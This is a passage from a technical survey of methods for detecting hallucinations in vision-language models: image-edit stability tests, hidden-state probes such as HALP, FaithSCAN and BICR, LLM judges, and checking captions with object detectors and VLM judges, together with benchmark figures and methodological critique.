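
Whether an edit is harmless depends on the question. Converting an image to greyscale doesn't change where the cat is, but it removes the information needed to answer "What colour is the car?" Mirroring a photograph doesn't change whether it shows a dog, but it swaps left and right. A slight blur may make a price tag unreadable. A stability test therefore needs edits chosen to suit each question, because the wrong edit can make it flag correct answers.

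Evidence that mild edits help is mixed. In an ablation of VL-Uncertainty on MM-Vet with LLaVA-1.5-7B, detection accuracy was 72.5% without edits, 74.3% with rephrased questions alone, 77.1% with blur alone and 82.1% with both. Zhang and colleagues then replaced blur with eleven other image edits. Sharpening did best at 74.3%, while cropping gave 67.4% and erasing parts of the image gave 64.7%. These runs seem to have included rephrasing, because the blur figure in that comparison did. If so, none of the eleven edits improved on rephrasing alone.

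Blur radii between 0.6 and 1.4 pixels gave the 82.1%. Radii of 0.1 to 0.5 gave 75.7%, radii of 0.6 to 1.0 gave 74.3%, and radii of 0.5 to 2.5 gave 76.2%. The range from 0.6 to 1.0 did worse than both a weaker and a stronger blur, which is hard to explain unless several points of these differences are chance. Every setting in the final method was the one that did best on these same 218 questions, so the 82.1% is probably too high for new questions.

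Two other papers found little benefit from mild edits alone. In FESTA's comparison, the entropy of answers to edited images averaged 0.62 on BLINK and 0.56 on VSR, below the 0.68 and 0.58 for repeated answers to the original image. In Liao and colleagues' ablation on CheXagent, light edits lowered the AUROC from 0.865 to 0.863, and strong edits lowered it to 0.857. Contrasting the clean image with the noisy one, without any other edit, raised it to 0.874.

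Dependence tests work better when they hide the part of the image that contains the evidence. Park and colleagues compared four ways of hiding image content in VAUQ on VisualCoT. With LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC was 0.733 when they hid random regions, 0.752 when they blanked the whole image, 0.778 when they hid the most attended patches, and 0.786 when they hid the region that people had marked as the evidence. The order was the same for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. Attention is a reasonable guide to the evidence on this dataset, but hiding the most attended patches raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03 over blanking the whole image.

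### What the extra passes cost

Park and colleagues timed several methods on VILP. The figures are seconds per question.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 1.82 |
| VAUQ | 0.73 | 2.16 |
| Semantic entropy | 7.05 | 12.4 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 13.6 | 20.2 |

VAUQ is fast because it runs the finished answer through the model again instead of generating more answers. VIG-TUQ does the same. It took 1.37 seconds on average, including the time to generate the answer, compared with 1.01 for token entropy and 4.69 for semantic entropy. Both methods need the model's probabilities and attention weights.

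VL-Uncertainty and FESTA need only the text of the replies, but they need many replies. FESTA gave stable results with about 16 extra replies per question and was tested with up to 112. VASE with ten clean and ten noisy samples needs 21 answers, and comparing every pair for entailment in both directions can take another 420 passes through the entailment model. Researchers can avoid most of this computation by comparing answers with and without the image only when training a probe on the model's hidden states.

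## Reading errors from hidden states and attention

Another group of detectors looks for signs of error in a VLM's hidden states. Word probabilities show only how the model ranks the possible next words, but the hidden states behind them also carry information about the image, the question and how the two relate. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FaithSCAN* that these states already encode many hallucinations while the model writes its answer. If so, a detector can find them in a single pass, without sampling more answers. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and estimates the chance that the answer is wrong.

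### How researchers build a probe

Researchers run the VLM on thousands of questions with known answers, save some of its hidden states, and mark each of its answers right or wrong. They then train a classifier to predict the marks from the hidden states, leaving the VLM unchanged. The simplest classifier is logistic regression:

P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Many probes use a small neural network instead.

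What a probe can learn depends on the token and layer it reads. In most VLMs the image comes before the question and each token draws only on earlier ones, so the state at the last image token contains nothing about the question. The state at the end of the prompt combines the image and the question, and is available before the model starts its answer. The states at the answer's tokens also reflect the words the model chose. Early layers have combined little of the input, and the last layers may specialize in predicting the next word and lose other information.

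A probe should also be tested on question collections that were not used in training. One hidden state of Qwen3-VL-8B contains 4,096 numbers, so a probe can easily pick up patterns that hold only for the collection it was trained on. Randomly splitting one collection into training and test questions won't reveal this, because both parts share those patterns.

### HALP: predicting errors before the first word

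*HALP* tests whether a probe can predict a hallucination before the VLM starts to answer. It compares three inputs: the average of the image encoder's output vectors, the hidden state at the last image token, and the hidden state at the last question token. It takes the two hidden states from five depths of the language model and trains a separate small network on each input. It uses 10,000 questions from six datasets, including POPE, MathVista and HaloQuest (which contains questions with false premises), training on 80% of them and testing on the rest. The table gives the AUROC for each VLM, with hidden states from the final layer.

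| Model | Image encoder | Last image token | Last question token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 |
| Phi-4-VL 5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| FastVLM 7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 |

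The last question token gave the best result for every model except FastVLM. Its AUROC rose from 0.717 at the first layer to 0.935 at the last for Gemma 3, and from 0.500 to 0.903 for LLaVA-NeXT. For Molmo and Llama 3.2, AUROC was highest halfway through the network. On FastVLM, no input at any depth exceeded an AUROC of 0.71, so the same method can fail on a similar model.

These AUROCs may overstate how well the probes separate right answers from wrong ones among similar questions. The average AUROC for the last question token was 0.873 over all questions, but it ranged from 0.456 to 0.863 within the eight question domains, which include reading text and spatial reasoning. This suggests that part of the overall score comes from telling hard kinds of question from easy ones. The lowest figure, for questions about video and the order of events, comes from only about 34 test questions, but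 the probes also did poorly on questions about famous people and places (0.694).

False alarms are common even with a high AUROC, because hallucinations are fairly rare. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, the probe for Molmo caught 80% of the hallucinations, but 46% of its warnings were false. The researchers chose that threshold on the test questions, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse. The reported AUROC is higher for object errors than for attribute errors, but the two values may be swapped, because one table lists 3,493 object questions and 1,622 attribute questions while another lists the reverse.

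A probe that runs before generation scores only the question, so if the VLM samples a correct answer on one try and a wrong one on the next, both get the same score.

### FaithSCAN: combining several signals

Tong and colleagues' detector runs after the model has answered. It collects the log probability and entropy of each answer token, each answer token's hidden state from one layer, and the image encoder's patch vectors. A small network reduces each of these signals to 64 numbers, weights them differently for each example, and outputs the probability of a hallucination.

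The researchers chose the layer by testing each three times on 100 examples. The earliest and latest layers did worst for all three VLMs, so they used a layer two-thirds of the way through LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, and one halfway through InstructBLIP. Among the signals from the answer's tokens, the hidden states helped most, entropy came second and log probability added little. The image signals were weak on their own. Adding the patch vectors helped on POPE, where the errors concern objects, but helped little or inconsistently on two sets of more varied questions.

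For each of three question sets, they trained the detector on 2,000 examples and tested it on up to 1,000. The table compares its AUROC with those of three other methods.

| Model | Question set | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Logistic regression | FaithSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | HalLoc-VQA | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.754 |
| InstructBLIP | HaloQuest | 0.537 | 0.515 | 0.735 | 0.713 |
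| InstructBLIP | VQA v2 | 0.565 | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | HalLoc-VQA | 0.683 | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.779 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | HaloQuest | 0.595 | 0.716 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | VQA v2 | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.592 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HalLoc-VQA | 0.559 | 0.750 | 0.672 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HaloQuest | 0.606 | 0.631 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VQA v2 | 0.532 | 0.777 | 0.675 | 0.695 |

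FaithSCAN beat semantic entropy in all nine cases and logistic regression in seven. Among the nine methods Tong and colleagues compared, it had the highest AUROC in only three cases. On Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three VLMs, P(True), which needs no training, did better than FaithSCAN on two of the three question sets.

The time savings were modest. With Qwen3-VL, 100 questions took about 1,740 seconds with FaithSCAN, 2,030 with semantic entropy and 1,170 with P(True).

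### MTRE: the first ten words

A short answer can begin with the same words whether it is right or wrong. If a VLM miscounts and writes "There are five circles", the error only appears at "five". *Diverging Towards Hallucination* (Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai, 2025) therefore uses the first ten tokens of the answer. Its method, MTRE (Multi-Token Reliability Estimation), uses the logits for the whole vocabulary, 32,000 numbers per token, rather than the inner layers.

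A small network converts each token's logits into pᵢ, the probability that the answer is truthful. The method then adds up the evidence over the first k tokens:

Λ = Σ log [pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]

A negative total means the answer is probably wrong. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the terms are 0.41, 0.41 and −1.39, and the total is about −0.6. Using only the first token would have classified the answer as correct. The sum treats the tokens as independent pieces of evidence, but neighbouring words in a sentence are not independent, so the size of the total is not a reliable measure of confidence.

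Zollicoffer and colleagues tested four older open VLMs with 7 billion parameters each. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the models. The first-token probe, an earlier method, trains a linear classifier on the logits of only the first token.

| Question set | P(True) | First-token probe | MTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting overlapping circles | 0.689 | 0.871 | 0.924 |
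| Counting overlapping triangles | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.913 |
| Counting line intersections | 0.577 | 0.888 | 0.896 |
| MathVista | 0.557 | 0.714 | 0.713 |

The later tokens helped when the model counted shapes but made almost no difference on the line drawings and MathVista. The gain over the first-token probe was about 5 points when the VLMs judged their own MathVista answers and the detector had to tell whether that judgement was correct. The paper's summary reports an average gain of 9.4 points, more than in any of these four tests.

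The counting results may also have a simpler explanation. Every picture in the circle and triangle sets contains either three or four shapes, so an answer of "five" is always wrong. The logits show which number the model wrote, so a probe could learn to flag "five" without detecting any doubt in the model. The line drawings are similarly limited to zero, one or two intersections.

### BICR: training with a blacked-out image

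An ordinary probe sees only hidden states from normal use, which don't show what the model would have done without the image. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, argue that such a probe cannot tell an answer based on the image from one based on the language prior. Their method, BICR (Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking), includes the comparison in the training:

1. The VLM processes the question with the real image, and the software saves the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt.
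2. The VLM processes the same question with a black image of the same size, and the software saves the state at the same position.
3. One probe scores both states. Each score is an estimate of the probability that the model's answer is right.
4. Training penalizes the probe for errors in its scores on the real image. For questions the VLM answered correctly, it adds a penalty if the score with the real image isn't sufficiently higher than the score with the black one.

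If p_real and p_black are the two scores and γ is the required gap, the added penalty is:

ranking penalty = max(0, γ − (p_real − p_black))

With γ = 0.2 and scores of 0.8 for the real image and 0.7 for the black image, the penalty is 0.1. If the score for the black image falls to 0.6 or lower, the penalty is zero. After training, the probe needs only the pass with the real image, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary probe.

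The researchers trained a probe for each of five VLMs on 20,000 questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs. They tested the probes on 30,514 questions, 41% from GQA and the rest from other datasets. On the pooled test questions, BICR's average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary probe with the same type of network and the same tuning. In a separate test, removing only the ranking penalty lowered the AUROC from 0.786 to 0.753.

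It is less clear what the probe learns from the black images. It could avoid the ranking penalty by learning to tell a black image from a photograph, which would not help with two real photographs. The researchers describe the difference between the two states as an indirect measure of whether the model used the image. They also tested the probes on questions where a VLM's behaviour didn't depend on the image, and BICR's confidence had a significantly lower squared error than the other methods' in 31 of 35 comparisons.

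### Probes on new question sets

A probe can raise its pooled AUROC by recognizing which set a question comes from. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' results imply that Qwen3-VL answered about 89% of the POPE questions correctly, but only about 24% of the ten-option questions in MMMU-Pro. A probe that gave every POPE answer high confidence and every MMMU-Pro answer low confidence would therefore score well on the pool, even though it couldn't separate right from wrong answers within either set.

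When the researchers averaged the AUROC across question sets, weighting each set equally, BICR's fell to 0.681 and the ordinary probe's to 0.684. So the ranking penalty didn't improve the ordering of answers within a typical set. It did improve calibration, with an ECE of 0.138 against 0.213 for the ordinary probe. The table gives the AUROC by question set for two of the VLMs and omits a set of only 60 questions.

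| Question set | Qwen3-VL-8B: ordinary probe | Qwen3-VL-8B: BICR | InternVL3.5-14B: ordinary probe | InternVL3.5-14B: BICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (used in training) | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.765 | 0.771 |
| POPE | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| GMAI-MMBench (medical images) | 0.684 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.646 |
| MME-Finance (financial charts) | 0.710 | 0.701 | 0.703 | 0.678 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 0.658 | 0.663 | 0.538 | 0.557 |
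| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 0.658 | 0.665 | 0.567 | 0.593 |

Both probes worked on POPE, which also uses everyday photographs, but lost much of their accuracy on medical images, charts and university-level questions. On the financial charts, P(True) scored 0.796 for Qwen3-VL and 0.818 for InternVL3.5, higher than either probe.

Tong and colleagues ran a harder test, training FaithSCAN on one question set and testing it on another. Its AUROC averaged 0.59 over nine such pairs and three VLMs, compared with 0.75 when the training and test questions came from the same set. Logistic regression also averaged 0.59 on the new sets, so FaithSCAN's more complex design gave almost no advantage there. FaithSCAN did worse than guessing in three of the 27 cases. Its lowest AUROC was 0.393, for a LLaVA-NeXT detector trained on HalLoc-VQA and tested on HaloQuest, whose false premises lead to a different kind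 of error.

Training on several question sets together raised FaithSCAN's AUROC to between 0.638 and 0.796, but most of those tests used question sets that were also in the training data. These results weaken the claim that probes detect a general signal of error. Probes seem to learn mainly what errors look like on questions similar to those they were trained on, though some of this carries over to other questions.

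A probe trained on one VLM cannot be used on another. The hidden states of the five models in the BICR tests range from 2,560 to 5,376 dimensions, and even when two models have hidden states of the same size, the same position may not mean the same thing in both. Developers therefore have to collect new labelled answers and train a new probe for each VLM.

### Labels from a language model

Thousands of labelled answers are expensive to produce by hand, so all three of the larger studies used a language model as the judge. Each compared its judge with people on a small sample:

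| Study | Judge | Answers checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HALP* | GPT-4 | 200 | 97% |
| Tong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 per question set | 95% to 99% |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | gpt-5-mini | 350 | 98.3% |

High agreement with people is weaker evidence that a judge is accurate when errors are rare. Only about 11% of the answers in *HALP* were hallucinated, so a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people on about 89% of typical answers. The other two studies also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It was 0.966 for gpt-5-mini and between 0.80 and 0.95 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which suggests that these judges' labels are mostly sound. However, Tong and colleagues left ambiguous questions out of this check, and a judge is most likely to be wrong on those.

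Judges also make particular kinds of mistakes. Tong and colleagues' judge accepted "at least 6 pages" when the correct count was eight. The prompt for GPT-4 in *HALP* contains the question, the reference answer and the model's answer but no image, so the judge can't check details that the reference answer omits. A probe can learn such mistakes from its training labels, and a test that uses the same judge would count them as successes. Poor transfer to new question sets still seems a bigger problem than a few percent of wrong labels.

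### Signals that need little or no training

Some detectors avoid part of this problem by using internal signals that researchers already know how to interpret. One such signal comes from the logit lens. A VLM normally turns its last hidden state into word probabilities by multiplying it by an output matrix. The logit lens applies the same step to the hidden states of image tokens, often in earlier layers, which gives each image patch its own list of likely words. If a caption mentions a dog and a vase, and the highest probability over all patches is 0.40 for "dog" but 0.001 for "vase", the detector flags the vase as a possible hallucination. This method requires no training beyond choosing a threshold.

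The method suits objects better than relations, because no single patch represents "to the left of". ContextualLens, by Phukan and colleagues (2025), compares hidden states directly instead of converting them into words. If the state for the word "vase" is not similar to the state of any image token, the detector flags the word. The states also reflect the surrounding text and image, which may help with attributes and relations. Tong and colleagues describe both approaches as ways to locate errors at the level of objects or patches, but didn't include either in their comparison.

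SVAR, a detector that Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe, classifies objects as real or hallucinated by the share of middle-layer attention that goes to the image. If 30% of the attention goes to the image when the model writes "dog" and 8% when it writes "vase", the vase is more suspect. MetaToken also uses attention to the image. But a high share shows only that the image contributed to the word. A model that mistakes a lamp for a vase may attend heavily to the patches that show the lamp.

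*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measures two kinds of uncertainty separately, conflict and ignorance. Its method, EUQ, treats the features just before the model's output scores as evidence for or against a word. It combines them with Dempster's rule, which allows each source to leave part of its support unassigned. Conflict is high when strong pieces of evidence disagree, and ignorance is high when there is little evidence of any kind.

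Suppose one feature gives "dog" a support of 0.6 and leaves 0.4 unassigned, while another gives 0.5 against "dog" and leaves 0.5 unassigned. Before the rule rescales the results, the conflict is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the ignorance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If one feature instead gives 0.1 for "dog" and the other gives 0.1 against it, the conflict is 0.01 and the ignorance is 0.81. The probability of "dog" might be close to a half in both cases, so it could not distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

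On four open VLMs with up to about 8 billion parameters, the researchers found that hallucinations came with high conflict, and failures on images unlike the training data came with high ignorance. They report that both scores consistently beat strong competing methods. The distinction is useful because high ignorance may mean that the system should decline the image altogether, while high conflict suggests checking a particular claim. However, the scores can miss an error that all the model's evidence supports. If two features each give a support of 0.8 to a fork that isn't in the image, the conflict is zero and the ignorance is only 0.04, so the answer would look safe.

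## Checking captions against the image with object detectors

If a VLM describes a fork that isn't on the table and all of its internal signals support the fork, no method that uses only that model can detect the error. Word probabilities, sampled answers and stated confidence all have this limit because they come from the model that misread the image. Supporters of external checking conclude that a second system has to check the image. This is often an open-vocabulary object detector, a model that takes an image and any word or phrase, draws a box around each matching region and gives each box a confidence score. Other systems read text in the image or answer questions about it.

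### One caption, claim by claim

Suppose a VLM writes "A man in a black hat stands beside two bicycles. The sign above him reads OPEN." The photograph shows one bicycle, and the sign reads OPERA. A checker splits the caption into claims, turns each claim into a query, and compares each result with its claim. The results below are made up.

| Claim | Query | Checked by | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
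| There is a man | "man" | object detector | one box, 0.82 | supported |
| There is a hat | "hat" | object detector | one box, 0.55 | supported |
| The hat is black | "What colour is the hat?" | question-answering model | "black" | supported |
| There are two bicycles | "bicycle" | object detector | one box, 0.71 | contradicted |
| The man is beside the bicycles | "Where is the man?" | question-answering model | "next to a bicycle" | supported |
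| The sign reads OPEN | all text in the image | text reader | "OPERA" | contradicted |

The simplest way to decide whether an object is supported is to use a threshold. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) treats an object as unsupported if the detector GLIP finds no box for it above a set confidence. Other systems pass all the results to a language model or a VLM, which decides.

A system can create errors when it splits a caption into claims. "The dog is white" and "the dog is black" are both misleading about a black and white dog, so the prompt in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) keeps several values of one property in a single claim. It allows "sitting and wagging its tail" to be split because these are separate actions.

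Researchers disagree about how to check hedged wording. The prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026) removes the hedge, so "there may be a frisbee" becomes "there is a frisbee" and counts as false if the image has no frisbee. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, remove uncertain objects from the check. The first rule can penalize a model for a guess it marked as uncertain, while the second lets a model avoid penalties by hedging everything. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) adds that some object mentions assert nothing and don't need checking.

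### Correcting captions with a detector

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, built a pipeline that corrects a VLM's answer as well as checking it:

1. GPT-3.5 lists the main objects in the answer.
2. A template asks whether each object is present and how many there are, and GPT-3.5 writes questions about attributes such as colour and position.
3. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, finds and counts the objects. BLIP-2 answers the attribute questions.
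4. The software turns the results into statements such as "There is no umbrella."
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the answer to agree with the statements and adds the coordinates of the boxes, so that a reader can check them.

The table gives the results on 300 adversarial POPE questions.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73.3% | 80.7% | 84.7% | 77.3% |
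| MiniGPT-4 | 55.0% | 82.3% | 41.3% | 80.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 56.3% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 79.3% |
| Otter | 66.7% | 83.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% |

The four models' accuracies differed by up to 18 points before correction and by at most 2.3 points afterward, so the corrected answers seem to reflect Grounding DINO more than the VLMs. The corrected answers are also "no" for about one in five objects that POPE lists as present. Some of these answers may be right, since RePOPE found errors in the official labels. On the random questions, LLaVA's accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 87.7%.

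MME, another set of yes-or-no questions, has a maximum score of 200 per category. Woodpecker raised LLaVA's score from 95 to 160 on counting and from 78 to 155 on colour, but only from 53 to 55 on position. Yin and colleagues suggest that the gain on position was small because BLIP-2 reasons poorly about position and GPT-3.5 may not understand box coordinates well enough to work out where objects are.

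### Scoring a caption by its supported facts

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, grade free-form answers, which mix description with opinion and background knowledge. ChatGPT first picks out the parts that describe the image, and it agreed with human labels on 90.7% of them. It then splits these parts into "atomic facts", each about one object, relation, colour, count or other property. A verifier model judges whether the image supports each fact:

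FaithScore = supported facts ÷ all facts

If the verifier accepts six of an answer's eight facts, the answer scores 0.75. Omissions don't affect the score, so Jing and colleagues recommend reporting answer length alongside it.

FaithScore's accuracy depends on its verifier's accuracy. Of seven verifiers tested on 1,380 human-labelled facts, LLaVA-1.5 was the most accurate at 85.1%, and the original LLaVA was the least accurate at 67.2%. FaithScore had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of whole answers, compared with 0.20 for CLIPScore, which measures image-text similarity, and 0.17 for CHAIR, which uses a fixed list to measure invented objects. This comparison favours FaithScore because the human ratings were calculated in nearly the same way. The annotators started from ChatGPT's list of facts, and their ratings depended on the share of facts they marked as false.

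Jing and colleagues then used LLaVA-1.5 to grade six VLMs, including itself, and it came first on both question sets. It may have been the best of the six, but a model that verifies its own output is likely to mark its own misreadings as correct, a problem that a second system should solve. The ranking also changed when models were scored by the share of sentences without a false fact. On one of the two sets, the earlier LLaVA fell from second to fourth place, and mPLUG-Owl rose from fourth to second.

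### Giving a strong VLM tools

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents UNIHD, a system in which a VLM, either GPT-4V or Gemini Pro Vision, chooses the tools for checking each claim and writes their queries. Grounding DINO finds objects, MAERec reads text, and a Google search checks facts about the world. The VLM answers questions about attributes itself, then uses the image and the collected evidence to label each claim as hallucinated or not, with a reason.

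To test the system, they built MHaluBench, which contains 200 captions and 200 answers to questions, all from three VLMs, along with 220 generated images. Three annotators labelled each claim, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). The table gives the macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound claims) on the captions and answers.

| VLM | Alone, no examples | Alone, two examples | UNIHD |
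|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75.0 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 62.3 | 74.7 | 77.4 |

Showing the VLM two worked examples helped more than the tools. The tools added about 2.5 points to either VLM, mostly on text in images and on world facts. They barely helped with attributes, which is unsurprising because the VLM was answering its own questions there. With GPT-4V, UNIHD caught 85% of the false claims but also flagged 22% of the true ones. In some failures a tool returned wrong evidence, and in others GPT-4V's initial judgment didn't change despite correct evidence. The test supplied claims already split, so it doesn't measure splitting errors. *ZINA* (2025), a later detection paper, still uses MHaluBench but calls its labels coarse.

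### Replacing CHAIR's fixed list

ALOHa removes CHAIR's limit of 80 object classes. ChatGPT extracts the objects named in the caption and in human-written captions of the same image. The objects from the human-written captions, plus any that an object detector finds in the image, serve as references. A text model converts each object name to a vector, and ALOHa pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects so that total similarity is as high as possible. Each object's score is its similarity to its match, so calling a wolf a dog lowers the score less than calling it a potato. The caption's score is the lowest of its object scores. If "dog" has a similarity of 1.0, "bench" 0.8 and "kite" 0.3, the caption scores 0.3 and "kite" is the likely hallucination.

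Petryk and colleagues tested ALOHa on 400 captions with human labels. In captions that contained an error, ALOHa's lowest-scoring object was a hallucination 20.3% of the time, against 6.7% for CHAIR's mismatches. Both figures are low partly because some of the errors are in verbs and relations rather than objects. They also tested captions with one object swapped for a wrong one. When the objects came from CHAIR's list, CHAIR located the error 79.0% of the time and ALOHa 40.0%. On a set that includes objects outside the list, ALOHa located 45.2% of the errors and CHAIR 14.4%.

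Unlike Woodpecker, which checks captions against the image, ALOHa relies almost entirely on comparing them with human captions of the same image. Removing the detector's objects lowered its average precision, which measures how well it ranks faulty captions above sound ones, only from 48.6 to 48.4. A new photograph has no human captions, and Petryk and colleagues report that with detections alone ALOHa does worse than CLIPScore.

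### One similarity for the whole caption

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, use a CLIP-type model, which needs neither human captions nor claim splitting. If c is the caption's vector and v the image's, the score is:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 stretches the scores, because the observed cosines ranged from about 0 to 0.4. The method scores about 4,000 image-caption pairs per minute on one consumer graphics card. Given a true caption and a copy with one object swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the method scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time.

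Flagging a single caption is harder because there is no true version to compare it with. Suppose a true caption scores 0.75, its false copy scores 0.725, and an accurate caption of a different photograph scores 0.65. A threshold of 0.70 would accept the false caption and reject the accurate caption of the other photograph. CLIP encodes the whole caption as one vector, so a single wrong word in a long description changes the score very little. The score also doesn't show which word is wrong. In Petryk and colleagues' test on human-labelled captions, CLIPScore had an average precision of 40.1, against 33.8 for the baseline.

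### False alarms and misses in newer detectors

Woodpecker and UNIHD assume the detector is more reliable than the caption, but recent tests give reasons to doubt this. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), Grounding DINO gave a score of 0.598 to a handbag in a photograph that showed only a shopping bag, and 0.408 to a real flag in another photograph. Any threshold that accepts the flag also accepts the handbag. The paper therefore sets a low threshold and has a VLM check the detections.

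*Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) measured the problem by pairing 2,098 descriptions of single objects with the wrong photographs. In 524 of these pairs, the photograph contained another object of the same category, for example a different man from the one described. The table gives the share of wrong descriptions that each checker accepted.

| Checker | Same category present | Category absent |
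|---|---|---|
| Detector score with a threshold | 80.7% | 44.2% |
| VLM asked yes or no | 9.2% | 0.9% |

Some of the 524 photographs did contain a matching object, so part of the first column is label noise. A stricter threshold would also lower the detector's figures, but it would miss more objects. The gap is still large, which suggests that detectors respond mainly to the noun and would accept "a man in a red hat" as a description of any man.

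Detectors also miss real objects. *DASH* (2025) had people check images in which the detector OWLv2 had not found a named object. The object was there in 5.2% of them, and 7.8% were ambiguous. The misses clustered in a few categories, such as pots and taps, even though the objects were plainly visible. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested detectors on street scenes with objects digitally added to the road. Detection varied between similar prompts with different wording, and detectors missed objects more often in some parts of the image.

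One remedy for detector errors is to combine detectors. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) removes an object from a caption only if none of three detectors finds it. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), which uses detectors to produce training data, found that a detector called OmDet often reported absent objects. Training LLaVA-1.5 on OmDet's output cut the share of responses with a hallucination from 52.7% to 19.3%, compared with 14.3% for Grounding DINO's output. Cross-checking detectors reduced the false positives. Another remedy is to treat a missing detection as only weak evidence that an object is absent. *VL-GenRM* (2025) instructs its judge that the list of detected objects may be incomplete and that a response can be right about something not on it.

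Counts are difficult to check even with a good detector, because a single missing or extra box makes the count wrong. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) found that lower thresholds produced too many boxes. It used GPT-5-mini to filter them one by one, but the filter sometimes failed when two similar objects overlapped. Relations are even harder to check, since boxes can place a man near a bicycle but can't show whether he is pushing it or repairing it.

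### Large VLMs as judges

These weaknesses have led many researchers to use a large VLM as the checker. In *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a language model splits a caption into short statements, and a VLM sees the image and each statement with the question "True or False?" The score is:

h = −log(max(p_true − p_false, ε))

Here ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm defined. A statement with probabilities of 0.90 for true and 0.05 for false scores 0.16, and one with 0.55 and 0.40 scores 1.90. A language model then removes from the caption any statement that scores above a threshold.

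*HalluScope* (2026) measured the share of hallucinations that each VLM judge found in captions from HalLoc, the dataset with word-level labels.

| Judge | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.1% | 42.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 73.2% | 64.2% |

GPT-5.5 found most errors of every kind, including relation errors, which object detectors barely cover. But it missed more than a third of the relation errors and correctly classified only 31.5% of them. These figures don't measure how often the judges flagged correct text.

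Judge models raise false alarms. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), people labeled 24.6% of answers as mirages, meaning answers that rely on an image the model was never given, while two judge models labeled 39.0% and 49.0% as mirages. The excess came from cases where the model had received an unrelated image, and people often read the answer as describing that image or acknowledging the problem. The two human annotators also disagreed on some answers. Their kappa was 0.665 on whether an answer was a mirage, which the paper calls substantial agreement, and 0.642 when choosing among four labels, which it calls moderate.

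Agreement with people is higher when the question is narrow. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether each of 1,045 descriptions of visual puzzles identified the right elements, and it agreed with people on 92.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.86.

A VLM judge can also detect an error and still not account for it in its verdict. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar et al., 2026) found that VLMs comparing two answers often choose the more informative one, even when they can detect that it conflicts with the image. Having the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image and then compare each with the corrected version reduced this bias by up to 17% and improved performance by up to 9.8%. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which judges identify an error in their written justification but don't lower the score. Asking about one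 claim at a time probably avoids some of this, because the judge isn't choosing between a more and a less informative answer.

### Shared errors and cost

Replacing the detector with a VLM weakens the original argument for a second system, because two VLMs may make the same mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found 11 questions on which three independently trained VLMs gave the same wrong answer with high confidence and without using the relevant part of the image. These were the only such cases in three sets of questions, so errors that meet all these conditions seem rare. Using a judge from the same family as the model it checks is a more obvious risk. In one case, GPT-5.2 was the judge but had also drafted the reference descriptions for *VRIQ*, so the researchers added Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge.

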